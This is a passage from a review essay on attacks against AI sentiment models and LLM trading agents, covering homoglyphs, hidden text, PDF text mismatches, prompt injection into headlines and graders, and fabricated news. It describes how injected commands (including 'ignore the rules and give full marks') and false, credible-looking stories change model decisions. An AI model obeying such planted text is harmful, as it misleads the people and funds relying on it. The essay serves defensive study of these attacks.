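In the last two columns, the share of days affected by homoglyphs equals the drop in matching accuracy, after rounding, for every model except FinBERT. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points, for example, and 44.5% of its days were affected. A count of changed trading decisions would be unlikely to match a count of headlines this closely for all nine models. The share of days affected by hidden text also closely follows the homoglyph column and has little relation to how often hidden text changed the scores. Hidden text reversed 86.4% of o3 Pro's scores but affected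 51.2% of its days, whereas it reversed 46% of GPT-4o mini's scores and affected 76.1% of its days. The trading results for these nine models are therefore weak evidence. The FinBERT results come from a more detailed part of the study.

### How one day's edit changes 14 months of returns

For FinBERT, Rizvani and colleagues reran the simulation for each stock on each day it had news, about 8,000 runs across the two attacks. Each run edited all of that day's headlines about one company and changed nothing else. They then compared the final return with the 19.22% earned with unaltered headlines.

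Homoglyphs lowered the fund's return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and hidden text by 3.18, or $36,700 and $31,800 on the $1 million starting capital. Editing headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 had the worst result for both attacks, cutting the return by 17.7 points to about 1.5%. Homoglyphs in headlines about Nvidia one day later raised the return by 4.58 points, the largest gain.

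The paper's abstract describes these as changes in annual returns, as does *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, but the simulation lasted 14 months. At a yearly rate, the clean return is about 16.3%, the average homoglyph loss is about 3.1 percentage points, and the worst loss is about 15 percentage points.

A single day's headlines have little direct influence on the fund's signal. The eight headlines that the system matched to Nvidia on 1 August had an average score of 0.45, and the hidden phrase lowered it to about -0.94. The change in the 7-day average is

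(-0.94 − 0.45) / 7 ≈ -0.20

and it lasts for seven days, until the edited day drops out of the window. This can push the signal below the threshold for buying. If the fund then fails to put $100,000 into a share that rises 5%, it misses a profit of $5,000, or half a percentage point.

The larger losses must come from later trades. A fund that didn't buy Nvidia has cash left over, which it may spend on other shares the next day. It then has less money for the purchases it would have made the following week, and the two portfolios can keep diverging. Rizvani and colleagues describe this as a cascading effect. After a week, though, the clean and the attacked fund receive the same signals again. If both moved to the holdings indicated by those signals, the gap would grow only in proportion to the size of the fund. A gap of $177,000 after 14 months suggests that the result depends heavily on how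 the simulation handles existing positions and spare cash.

The best and worst results come from consecutive days near the start of the test, which left the two portfolios more than 13 months to drift apart. Tesla's news on 28 February therefore need not have been especially important.

### The missing comparison

Rizvani and colleagues report only clean and attacked runs, so their results don't show how far a harmless change would move the return. They could have tested this by hiding a neutral phrase in the same headlines, or changing one share price by a cent, and running the simulation again. If such changes also moved the final return by several points, much of the 17.7-point change would reflect an unstable simulation and not the attack. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* did test random edits alongside its attack.

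The average loss is more convincing than the extremes, because random drift should produce gains about as often as losses. For homoglyphs, the average change was -3.67 points and the average absolute change was 4.46, so losses contributed about ten times as much as gains (4.07 points versus 0.40). This looks like a real effect, which makes sense if the headlines contained useful information.

Another possible explanation is that the clean run, which is a single result, was lucky. The ten models' clean returns ranged from 15.2% to 19.5%, and FinBERT's 19.22% was near the top. If that was unusually good for a system like this, almost any disturbance would tend to lower it. The thousands of repetitions do little to rule this out, because they all use the same ten companies and 14 months of prices. The gap between the best and worst models is also about the size of the average change from editing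 one day's headlines, so the paper's conclusion that financial models earn more than general ones has little support.

Two details raise further doubts. Homoglyphs reportedly changed the fund's decisions on every attacked day, and hidden text on only 77.3% of them. But if a day with no matched headlines counts as neutral, as it presumably does, homoglyphs would have lowered Nvidia's 7-day average by only about 0.06, a third as much as hidden text. Hidden text also seems almost never to have raised the return, since the average change was -3.18 points and the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 3.2. This is suspicious because a fund that wrongly sells a share should sometimes avoid a fall in the price.

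The study shows clearly that hidden text can reverse FinBERT's score and that look-alike letters can prevent a headline from being matched to its company. It also shows that one day of edited headlines can change this fund's later trades. The estimate that one day's edits would lose the fund about 3% of its capital is much less certain and may not apply to a fund with other trading rules.

### Getting the edits into a real fund

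Rizvani and colleagues inserted the edits into stored headlines just before the model received them. A real attacker's edits would have to survive every earlier step. The researchers conclude that changing "just one headline" on a random day can cause a substantial loss, but their simulated attacker changed every headline about the company that day, and on 1 August there were nine. If several publishers had written them, one dishonest editor could not have altered them all.

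The researchers asked people in the industry whether the threat was realistic. They invited 83 people in September 2025, and 27 replied. Most of those worked at asset managers and hedge funds, and 14 were quantitative researchers. Around 70% said using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Nine said their own organization used or planned to use it to score news sentiment.

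In the survey, 55.6% of respondents said it was somewhat realistic that manipulated or malicious news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, 33% said it was very realistic, and two people said it was not realistic. The question did not mention invisible edits, so the answers could reflect worry about ordinary fake news. The researchers chose whom to contact and do not claim that the results hold for the whole industry.

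The attack looks harder in light of another survey answer: sixteen of the 27 said that they get their news prepared by data vendors such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv. Rizvani and colleagues think an attacker is least likely to control this route. An edit by the original publisher might still pass through a vendor, but the researchers did not know whether vendors clean the text. Vendors also label stories by company, so a fund that relied on those labels would not lose a story because of a Cyrillic letter in its headline. A story can carry the label of a company that its headline is not about, however, so after searching Refinitiv for each company, the researchers had a language model match the headlines again.

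Funds that collect their own news are more exposed. Rizvani and colleagues checked four common scraping libraries in their default settings. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, newspaper3k removed some of it, and none of the four converted homoglyphs to ordinary letters. The researchers also class three trading platforms (Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB) as vulnerable because they do little or no cleaning by default. They informed the maintainers in September 2025. Backtrader, for instance, simulates trades and passes on whatever text its user supplies. A fund can add its own cleaning step, and a simple one that the researchers wrote reversed all the homoglyphs they used.

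Attackers may find it easier to reach sentiment models through social media than through news headlines. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) inserted 130 invisible characters into posts and pages on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered all of them. An ordinary user usually can't add hidden formatting to a post, but can paste in unusual characters.

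The attacker in the study wants to reduce the fund's earnings, which by itself makes the attacker no money. A company with bad news has a more obvious motive. If it spelled its own name with Cyrillic letters in the headline of a profit warning, a system like the simulated one would fail to count the warning against it. The company might explain the letters as a typing error, but it would have far more trouble explaining a hidden sentence about record profits, which anyone could find in the page's source.

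### Tests on newer models

In August 2025, Rizvani and colleagues tested GPT-5, the newest model in their study. Researchers have since tried related tricks on 2026 models, but not on financial headlines.

Homoglyphs still cause errors in some language models. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests how well models moderate disguised Chinese text. When look-alike characters from other scripts replaced some of the originals, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 67.8% to between 54.8% and 61.8%, depending on the test condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 55.4% to between 48.4% and 51.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within about a point of its original 68.2%. Recognizing a famous company's name in an English headline is probably easier than this task. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models undo most homoglyphs, but that an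 attacker can look for exceptions by asking the model about one character at a time. Gemini did not recognize one variant of the digit 7 that people could read easily. Financial texts are full of digits, so changing a figure may be a more promising attack than changing a name.

The success of hidden-text attacks has depended less on which model is attacked. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) studied PDF files, which many companies use for their reports and investor presentations. A PDF stores instructions for drawing the page, and it can separately store the page's text so that people can search it or have it read aloud. The two can differ, and in one example the page shows "SAFE" while some programs that extract the text return "FRAUD". Liu and Ming found 25 such mismatches, built test documents around them, and asked the models to summarize the documents or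 answer questions about them.

A mismatch counted as successful against a model if the invisible version appeared in the model's answer at least once in ten tries. Of the 25 mismatches, 21 succeeded on GPT-5.4, 18 on GPT-5.5, 15 each on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 12 on Gemini 3. Most of the successful ones worked in at least eight of the ten tries. Liu and Ming also ran a control test, which the trading study lacks. When they removed the mismatch from each document, left everything else unchanged and repeated the questions 1,260 times, the false content never appeared.

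Three Claude models of very different ability failed on the same 15 mismatches, so the cause is probably the software that extracts the text before the models receive it. A more capable sentiment model would not help a fund whose extraction software returns the wrong words. Treating each page as an image helps, because the model then works from what a person would see. Gemini's web version seemed to do this, and none of the 25 mismatches worked on it in documents of up to 80 pages. However, 21 worked in a 120-page document, and annual reports are often longer than that.

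## Prompt wording and instructions planted in the text

A firm that scores news with a general language model writes a request and pastes the news in after it. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, used a typical template with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They told the model to act as a financial expert, asked whether a headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, and allowed only the answers "YES", "NO" and "UNKNOWN". The template ended with the word "Headline:" and the headline.

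The model receives the request and the headline as one stretch of text, so it has to infer where the request ends from cues such as "Headline:". Chat systems add special tokens that mark who supplied each part, and developers train their models to give the operator's part priority. That makes the model more likely to treat the headline as material to judge, but this is a learned tendency that the format does not enforce. The template began with "Forget all your previous instructions". An attacker might well begin a command planted in a headline the same way, and the model would have little except position to distinguish the two.

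FinBERT was not trained to follow requests, so a planted command affects it only as more words to classify.

A firm that uses a prompted model can test how its prompt wording affects the output before it trades, but it can't control what other people write in the texts the model analyzes.

### The firm's own wording

James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi tested how wording affects investment judgements in CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026). They gave nine OpenAI models the same hypothetical figures in a favourable and an unfavourable form, using ten scenarios and 900 prompts per model. In an example from EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), one version gave 77% client retention for the year and the other gave the equivalent 23% churn.

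The wording most strongly and consistently affected assessments of client retention and drawdown (a portfolio's fall in value from its peak). Its effect was weaker or less consistent in the other scenarios, such as credit defaults, concentration risk and stress tests. CFA Institute's summary ranks these effects without giving their size, so it doesn't show how often a change of wording would alter a trade. Including both versions of the figures in the prompt reduced the effect most, while explaining framing bias there did not significantly help.

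A company can use the same effect, since it decides whether its press release says that 77% of customers stayed or that 23% left.

Irrelevant details can also affect a model's answers. Auburn University (2026) reports that Sirmans and colleagues gave models everything they needed to value a share, then added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier, and the old price influenced the valuation. Newer models were less susceptible to this and to framing, but more averse to losses. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, irrelevant cues changed the investment recommendations of GPT models while their probability estimates stayed close to the correct values. If the same holds for news, it may be safer to ask a model how likely an outcome is than to ask it for a recommendation.

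The order of the labels in a prompt may also cause errors. Columbia Business School reports that Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia found a strong tendency in ChatGPT and other models to choose the first option in a prompt, whatever its label. They did not test financial sentiment, but a prompt that lists "positive, neutral, negative" could raise scores. An equal rise in every score would not change a portfolio like Kirtac's, which ranks companies against one another. But the bias would probably affect ambiguous headlines most, and some companies have more of those than others, so the rankings could still change. A firm can check for this by scoring each headline twice, with the labels in opposite orders.

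The number of labels also matters. *SenseAI* (2026) reports that a model rated "strong revenues despite market conditions" as slightly bullish rather than bullish. With only three labels available, it might have rated the same phrase as positive.

Developers often add a few labelled examples to the prompt. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that three examples markedly improved the accuracy of Qwen and Llama models on several financial datasets. Accuracy changed little when the prompt had five examples instead of three, or when different examples were used. Individual labels can still change even when accuracy doesn't. Two prompts that are each right on 80% of headlines can disagree on as many as 40% of them if they get different headlines wrong.

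*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) investigates whether some of the sensitivity that researchers measure comes from vague prompts. One of its prompts for film reviews is the unfinished sentence "My feedback to the film is", which almost any word could complete. Others ask for the sentiment and list the permitted labels. Trading prompts usually ask for the sentiment and list labels too, so results from unfinished sentences may exaggerate how sensitive they are to wording.

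### Headlines without company names

Glasserman and Lin kept their request the same but replaced the names of companies and their main products in the headlines with "Blahblahblah". They used 129,431 headlines collected from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters, dated January 2015 to December 2022. They simulated a strategy that bought shares in companies with positive scores, sold short those with negative scores and held each position for about a day, ignoring trading costs.

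GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021. For headlines before that date, the model might have read what happened next, so the original headlines should have produced higher returns. The anonymous ones did better. Glasserman and Lin explain this by separating two effects of the name:

return with names = return without names + look-ahead + distraction

Look-ahead is the gain from knowing how the share price moved after the story, and it can't be negative. Distraction is the effect of everything else the model associates with the company. If the return is higher when company names are removed, distraction must be negative and outweigh look-ahead. The paper's example is the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which a model may call good news if it associates Google with a good year.

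The effect was strongest for large companies, which GPT-3.5's training data presumably covered most. After September 2021 the difference was no longer statistically significant, although it was close to significant for larger companies. Most of the distraction therefore seems to have come from training data about later events, which a model scoring today's news doesn't have.

Removing a company's name can remove useful information, although the calculation assumes it doesn't. A fall in the oil price, for example, is good for an airline and bad for an oil producer, so the model may need to know which company the text is about. The model may also still be able to identify the company after its name is replaced. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes later work in which models reconstructed masked company names and dates from small clues. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg,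 He and colleagues, 2026) surveys a newer method called entity neutering, which uses a language model to remove identifying details over several rounds.

### Commands from the writer

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction rather than as material to assess. People already try it outside finance. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* described two US court filings with tiny white text telling any AI model reviewing them to agree with the filing and help overturn an earlier denial. A court worker found the text after noticing that the spacing differed from that in the plaintiff's other documents. The incident is not evidence that the method works.

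Experiments on automatic graders give a better idea of that. A grader, like a sentiment model, reads a text and returns a score that the writer may want to raise. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, collected 100 student answers to each of 30 questions and had five language models grade them with and without added text. Their attacker could not see the model, the grading rules or the question, and had to add the same text to every answer. An attack counted as successful if the answer's score rose by any amount. Across all models and attacks, the average success rate was 56.9%.

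The simplest attack was a hand-written command, such as one telling the grader to ignore its rules and give full marks. The ranges below cover four sets of questions:

| Grader | Answers whose score rose | Average change, as a share of the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | +40% to +83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% to 91% | +20% to +76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64% to 99% | +12% to +43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% to 92% | +11% to +34% |
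| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% to 9% | -7% to +2% |

More capable graders were not reliably more resistant to the command. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini followed it more often, on average, than the small open model Qwen3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always resisted it, and on one set of questions the command lowered its scores. Li and colleagues link this resistance to Claude's safety training.

Claude did much worse against an attack that contained no command. The attacker put 32 invented graded answers before the real one, all with full marks regardless of quality. Claude then gave a higher score to between 20% and 72% of the real answers, depending on the question set. Prompts for graders and sentiment models often include genuine examples, so the invented ones look like part of the request. They would be too long for a headline but would fit in a long article or filing.

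In a third attack, another language model wrote the added text and revised it after seeing the scores. This attack was weaker and less consistent than the hand-written commands. Li and colleagues suggest that a bare score gives the attacking model too little information about why an attempt failed. An outsider attacking a trading firm's model usually would not see even the score.

Counting every rise as a success can exaggerate the effect. With GPT-5 mini, the machine-written text counted as a success on more than a fifth of the answers in each set but raised the average score by only about 3% of the scale or less. Some of those rises may have been ordinary variation between gradings. *LongPIBench* (2026) deals with this by also measuring how often a model produces the attacker's preferred output without an attack. In its paper-review task, one model did so 3% of the time without an injection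 and 100% of the time with each of six simple ones. When an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model summarized emails, most of the simple injections worked only 34% to 41% of the time, though one that imitated an authority worked 79% of the time.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a command planted in school essays raised their scores by 2 to 16 points on a 27-point scale, with an average increase of 6.43. The grading prompt had no protection against injection.

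Older experiments on models that judge other texts found a clearer advantage for the leading commercial models. A review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports average attack success rates of 50% to 68% for open models and 27% to 44% for models like GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The highest rate for a single attack was 73.8%, against the small open model Gemma-3-4B, using text refined by an automated search. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same figure, apparently from the same experiment, and concludes that a model's family and alignment training matter as well as its size. That conclusion fits the results for Claude and Gemini in the table.

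The review also reports that attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50% to 63% of the time. Synonym swaps transfer much less well because they depend on quirks of one model's embeddings. A planted instruction may work on any model that follows written instructions, so it gives an attacker who can't query a trading firm's model a better chance than synonym swaps do, as long as the firm uses a general language model.

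None of these experiments had models score financial news, where the rates may be lower. In a test on a trading agent, injected instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. A company would also find a command in a press release as hard to explain away as hidden text.

False statements may be more effective than commands. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested 3,000 injections in industrial documents, and 65.1% succeeded. The success rate was lowest, at 59.0%, for assigning goods to customs categories, the task most like sentiment labelling. Depending on the task, commands to override the request worked 36% to 58% of the time, and false information worked 74% to 97% of the time. A careful person might also believe the false information, so those cases are not necessarily adversarial examples.

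### A sentence about weak demand

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tried to influence models without using commands or false figures. They simulated a market in which two or three firms sell similar products and a language model sets each firm's price over 300 rounds. One firm could edit the market information that a rival's model received, but not the rival's instructions. It could write a price as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", list the firms in a different order, or add one sentence of commentary.

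Lee and Park measured the result by the firms' profits over the last 50 rounds:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the firms' average profit, π_N is their profit under normal competition, and π_M is their profit if they set prices together to earn as much as possible. Normal competition gives 0 and perfect cooperation gives 1. With the study's cost and demand figures, the firms break even at about -1.95.

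The most damaging sentence said that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening. These are the results with two firms:

| Model | Δ without the sentence | Δ with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | -0.15 | -3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -1.19 | -3.95 |
| Mistral-7B | -1.08 | -3.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | -1.75 | -2.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | -1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | -1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | -0.41 |

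With the sentence, the four open models set prices so low that the firms lost money on average, and the two GPT models left the firms with roughly zero profit. Larger models were not consistently safer. Among the Qwen models, the change in Δ was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters, 1.39 at 14 billion, 0.45 at 32 billion and 0.35 at 72 billion. It was 1.88 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Lee and Park tested whether any added sentence would have had the same effect. They put neutral sentences in the same place for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and none of the nine combinations of model and sentence produced a statistically significant change on its own.

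The evidence that reformatting alone changes decisions is weaker. Reformatted prices raised Llama-3.1-8B's Δ by an average of 1.28, but the model's score without any attack was -1.19 in the main experiment and 0.79 in the separate runs for the neutral sentences. That difference of 1.98 is larger than the apparent effect of reformatting. The effect of the sentence about weak demand is better supported, because it lowered Δ by 3.88 in the second set of runs as well.

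The attack in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* left the market numbers unchanged, but its largest effects came from adding a claim about demand. The paper's summary omits this addition and describes the attack as changing only how the market data was presented. The claim carried no information in the simulation, because demand was fixed and the prompt already described it. In a real market, weakening demand is news, and if the claim is true, a lower price or sentiment score may be the right response. A firm can delete such commentary from a pricing model's input, but not from a sentiment model's, because the commentary is the text the model has to score.

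## Fabricated news fed to trading agents

In Lee and Park's experiment, the sentence about weak demand worked because the models treated it as evidence. An attacker can go further by inventing an event, such as the arrest of a chief executive. A model that labels this false story negative has still classified the text correctly.

Let x be a company's news without the invented story and x' the same news with it. Unlike in an adversarial example, the careful reader's label changes along with the model's:

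f(x') = h(x') ≠ h(x)

Feeding fabricated news to a trading agent is called information injection. A model with better reading comprehension will still treat the story as true, because a person who had only the text would make the same mistake. Detecting the fabrication requires outside evidence, such as a company filing.

In a pipeline that scores sentiment, averaging scores across stories reduces the effect of a false one. A trading agent, in which a language model reads the news and decides which orders to place, may have no averaging step. Ordinary investors already use these agents. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of published agent designs, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026.

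### One agent and 62 templates

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), the same two researchers, Wang and Saxena, ran the largest test of false news on a trading agent. They built an agent that calls GPT-4o-mini once per decision. The prompt contains the share price, indicators calculated from past prices, available cash, any shares already held and the news. The prompt also includes an instruction to follow the trend, buying when the price is above its recent averages. The model outputs "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares.

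The researchers assumed an attacker who can only post text in public and does not know the prompt or the model. They inserted the false items directly into the agent's news, so they did not test whether a real feed would have picked them up.

They wrote 62 templates. Of these, 25 cover five techniques and 37 cover seven types of event. The main experiment ran the first 25 on 15 US stocks, ten times each, and compared them with 20 injected instructions:

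| What the attacker adds | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| A panel of fake price indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

Two of the false claims changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One was that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other was that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

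A second experiment used 22 of the event templates. Invented regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions, and news about executives, insider trading and short sellers changed 64%. Earnings and analyst news changed 46%, and general talk about a company's prospects changed 26%. Smaller experiments brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

### False news against planted commands

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap between 62% and 14% to the agent's purpose. A command to ignore its instructions conflicts with its trading policy, while acting on bad news follows that policy.

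The size of the gap depends partly on the set-up. A quarter of the commands were attempts to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Excluding those attempts, the commands' success rate is 16.2%. The one-sided selections also include an instruction to consider only the evidence they list, so they are partly commands themselves.

The researchers also labeled the added text as adversarial. When they removed the label and put the item first in the feed, the strongest event stories changed 60% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions on three stocks, up from 34%. They report no such test for the commands, whose effect might have grown as much.

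Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no advantage for false news. Their GPT-4.1 system, which divides the work among several agents, traded four large US stocks and Bitcoin over 61 days in early 2026. They replaced 10% of the news articles with invented ones, or added hidden instructions to 10% of the social media posts. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the final decision to the one the attacker wanted, and excluded days when the system would have made that decision anyway.

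| Attacker's aim | False articles | Instructions in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system sell | 21.8% | 29.8% |
| Make the system buy | 19.1% | 24.0% |

The instructions did slightly better, though neither difference is statistically significant. They told the agent which evidence to stress and what to conclude, which fits its task better than an order to abandon its own instructions. The false articles were at a disadvantage because each kept the sentiment score of the article it replaced, and that score often contradicted the new text. False news is a serious threat to trading agents, but these results don't show that it generally works better than commands.

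### What counts as a success

Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision without an attack at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely words. They ran the attacks at temperature 0.1, which allows a little randomness. With a₀ and q₀ for the original action and quantity, and a_r and q_r for those in attack run r, the success rate over R runs is

share of runs in which (a_r, q_r) ≠ (a₀, q₀)

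Any change in the agent's decision counts as a successful attack, so random variation could produce successes. The researchers ran the agent 150 times without an attack, ten times per stock, at temperature 0.1, and the decision never changed. Randomness therefore explains almost none of the 62% or the 14%.

This check doesn't show what happens when someone adds harmless text, as the researchers acknowledge. Some decisions may have been close to changing already. Injected commands changed more than half of the decisions on Amazon and on Nebius, a cloud computing company, but none on Apple or Micron. An irrelevant announcement might also have changed some of the Amazon and Nebius decisions. Lee and Park tested neutral sentences in their pricing experiment, and the same test would be easy to run here.

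The direction of the changes is better evidence that content matters, because harmless text would not move most of them toward the intended outcome. In the second experiment, 543 of 990 decisions changed, and 474 of those moved to the action the story was meant to produce. In another 60, the agents cancelled a planned purchase after bad news, and only nine moved in the opposite direction. By the stricter measure, which counts only the intended action, the success rate is 48%.

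Some of these successes may not have affected a trade. The agent held no shares in the main experiment, and its prompt describes selling as a way to close a holding, so changing "hold" to "sell" would have had no effect unless the program treats the order as a short sale. This applies to the two templates that succeeded every time, because the agent's original decision was "hold" on ten of the 15 stocks. It had decided to buy the other five, and a false report of an arrest stopped those purchases.

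The same issue affects the paper's comparison of hold and buy decisions. Fake indicator panels changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. The panels are written to encourage buying, which the second group was going to do anyway, so the 12% is weak evidence of resistance. The two figures also come from different stocks, since each stock had only one original decision.

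When the researchers gave the agent shares in five companies, it decided to sell even without an attack, whether or not the holding was in profit, and the attack's measured success rate was 0%. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether false news makes an agent sell shares it would have kept, which is probably what an owner would fear most.

Changed decisions did not always lose money. In a two-month simulation with six stocks and $10,000 of capital, a single false news item left the account slightly better off on average. Repeating a positive item every day raised the final value by $1,309 on average, mostly because of Micron stock, but also exposed the account to larger falls. Repeating the false report of an arrest lowered the final value by $309.

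### The named source and the word "breaking"

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from one version of the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase that marked the report as unconfirmed lowered the success rates of the strongest stories by 60% to 80%. The researchers conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

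The fall to zero comes from one template on one stock, with five runs per version. Since the agent's decisions barely vary between runs, the five runs are close to a single observation. The edits also changed the report's content as well as its style. One removed a mention that the exchange had halted trading in the share. Another removed "this morning", without which the arrest could be old news that the price already reflects. A careful reader would also give the shortened report less weight.

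In the tests described in the review, newer models sold their shares even after a report that named no source.

A fabricated story has to be about the right company. In one of the paper's other tests, stories that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. Competing news matters less. In another test, a single false claim still had a 100% success rate on the three stocks tested after up to 240 other headlines were added. But those headlines were invented commentary about the wider economy, and none contradicted the claim. A real report that the executive was at work that day would be a much harder test.

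### Larger models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each. These are the shares of decisions that changed:

| Model | False facts | Market mood | Fake indicators | Invented sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

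GPT-4o could compare the fake indicators with the real ones in its prompt, but it had nothing to check a report of an arrest against. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is no better, but this is true only of the overall average. GPT-5 changed its decision after false facts less than half as often as GPT-4o. GPT-5's 60% rate for fake indicators comes from one item and 15 decisions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is worse at spotting them.

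The false facts never changed GPT-5's decision on the two stocks where it would otherwise have chosen to hold. The paper treats this as a narrow form of resistance. Holding may just be the correct decision, because an agent without shares has nothing to sell when bad news arrives.

How a fabricated item is presented can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a marker identified the text as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate rose only from 67% with the marker to 72% as a headline. A developer who tests a model only with labelled attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that it is immune.

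### Several agents instead of one

Many trading systems split decisions among several copies of a language model. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs on eight stocks, with one fabricated news item per technique, and counted only changes of action. The single agent's decision changed 75% of the time.

- In the linear design, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. The decision changed 28% of the time.
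- In the star design, three analysts with different specialities report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. The decision changed 9% of the time.
- In the debate design, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and a trader then reads the whole discussion. The decision changed 74% of the time.

These rates use the single agent's original decision as the baseline. If the baseline is instead each design's own decision without an attack, the rates are 31%, 10% and 84%. The false story appeared in an analyst's output every time, but in the star design the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing. The researchers did not test whether the star design would act on a true report of an arrest, and a system that ignored all dramatic news would also score well.

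Debate probably fails because the analysts all start from the same false story, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

Na and colleagues found that which design resists attack best depends on whether the attacker wants the system to buy or sell. When three GPT-4.1 analysts voted, false articles made the system sell 0.7% of the time and buy 44.2% of the time. On 44.6% of the days that counted, at least one of the two other analysts already favoured buying, so the deceived analyst could complete a majority. When one agent instead read all three reports, false articles made the system sell 5.6% of the time and buy 23.6% of the time. Repeated runs of the same test differed by about four percentage points on average, far less than the gap between 0.7% and 44.2%.

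Other researchers have attacked these systems in different ways. According to Na and colleagues, TradeTrap (2025) disturbs the tools and records inside a trading system, which requires access to the operator's software. Wang and Saxena describe *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) as a study of harmless-looking social media posts. It found that arranging the agents suitably and instructing the coordinator carefully can weaken the posts' effect.

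### Small edits to real Bitcoin news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes small false changes to real news, whereas most of the stories so far are dramatic inventions. The program may reverse the direction of a price move, alter a figure, replace the cause of an event or attribute the news to a related company. It keeps a version only if one model rates it close to the original and another fails to flag it as misinformation. If the second model flags it, the program rewrites the item in a different style and tries again.

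The program also learns which changes work. If a type of change s has already altered h_s of the agent's decisions, its weight in the next round is

w_s = 1 + α × h_s

and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With α = 1, a type that has altered three decisions is four times as likely to be chosen as one that has altered none. This requires seeing how the agent responds, which someone who only posts news usually can't do.

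The researchers tested the program on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, adding false news items every day. False items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* instead reports 69% as the share of false items that reached the agent, which is a different quantity. On 16 of the 60 days (26.67%), the agent made a different decision than it did in the run without false items.

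Some of that effect came from the agent's system prompt, which the attack could also edit, for example to make the agent overconfident or more afraid of losses. Without those edits, the decision changed on 14 days.

Liu and colleagues don't report a second run without an attack, so their results can't show how many of the 16 days would have differed anyway. The agent also has a memory, so one changed decision can affect later ones. The returns suggest a lot of chance variation. The attack lowered the return slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%, while three rival attacks that changed fewer decisions raised it to between 39.86% and 52.73%.

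The 26.67% is not directly comparable with the 62% for GPT-4o-mini because the edits were subtler and the agent, asset and access differed. The result does show that false news can change some trades without being sensational.

### Three newer models and four real hoaxes

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes both recording where a news item came from and looking for a second source before acting on it. Working systems may still have these checks. Wang and Saxena examined the seven designs with published code and found that none can place an order, so anyone who trades with one has to add parts to it.

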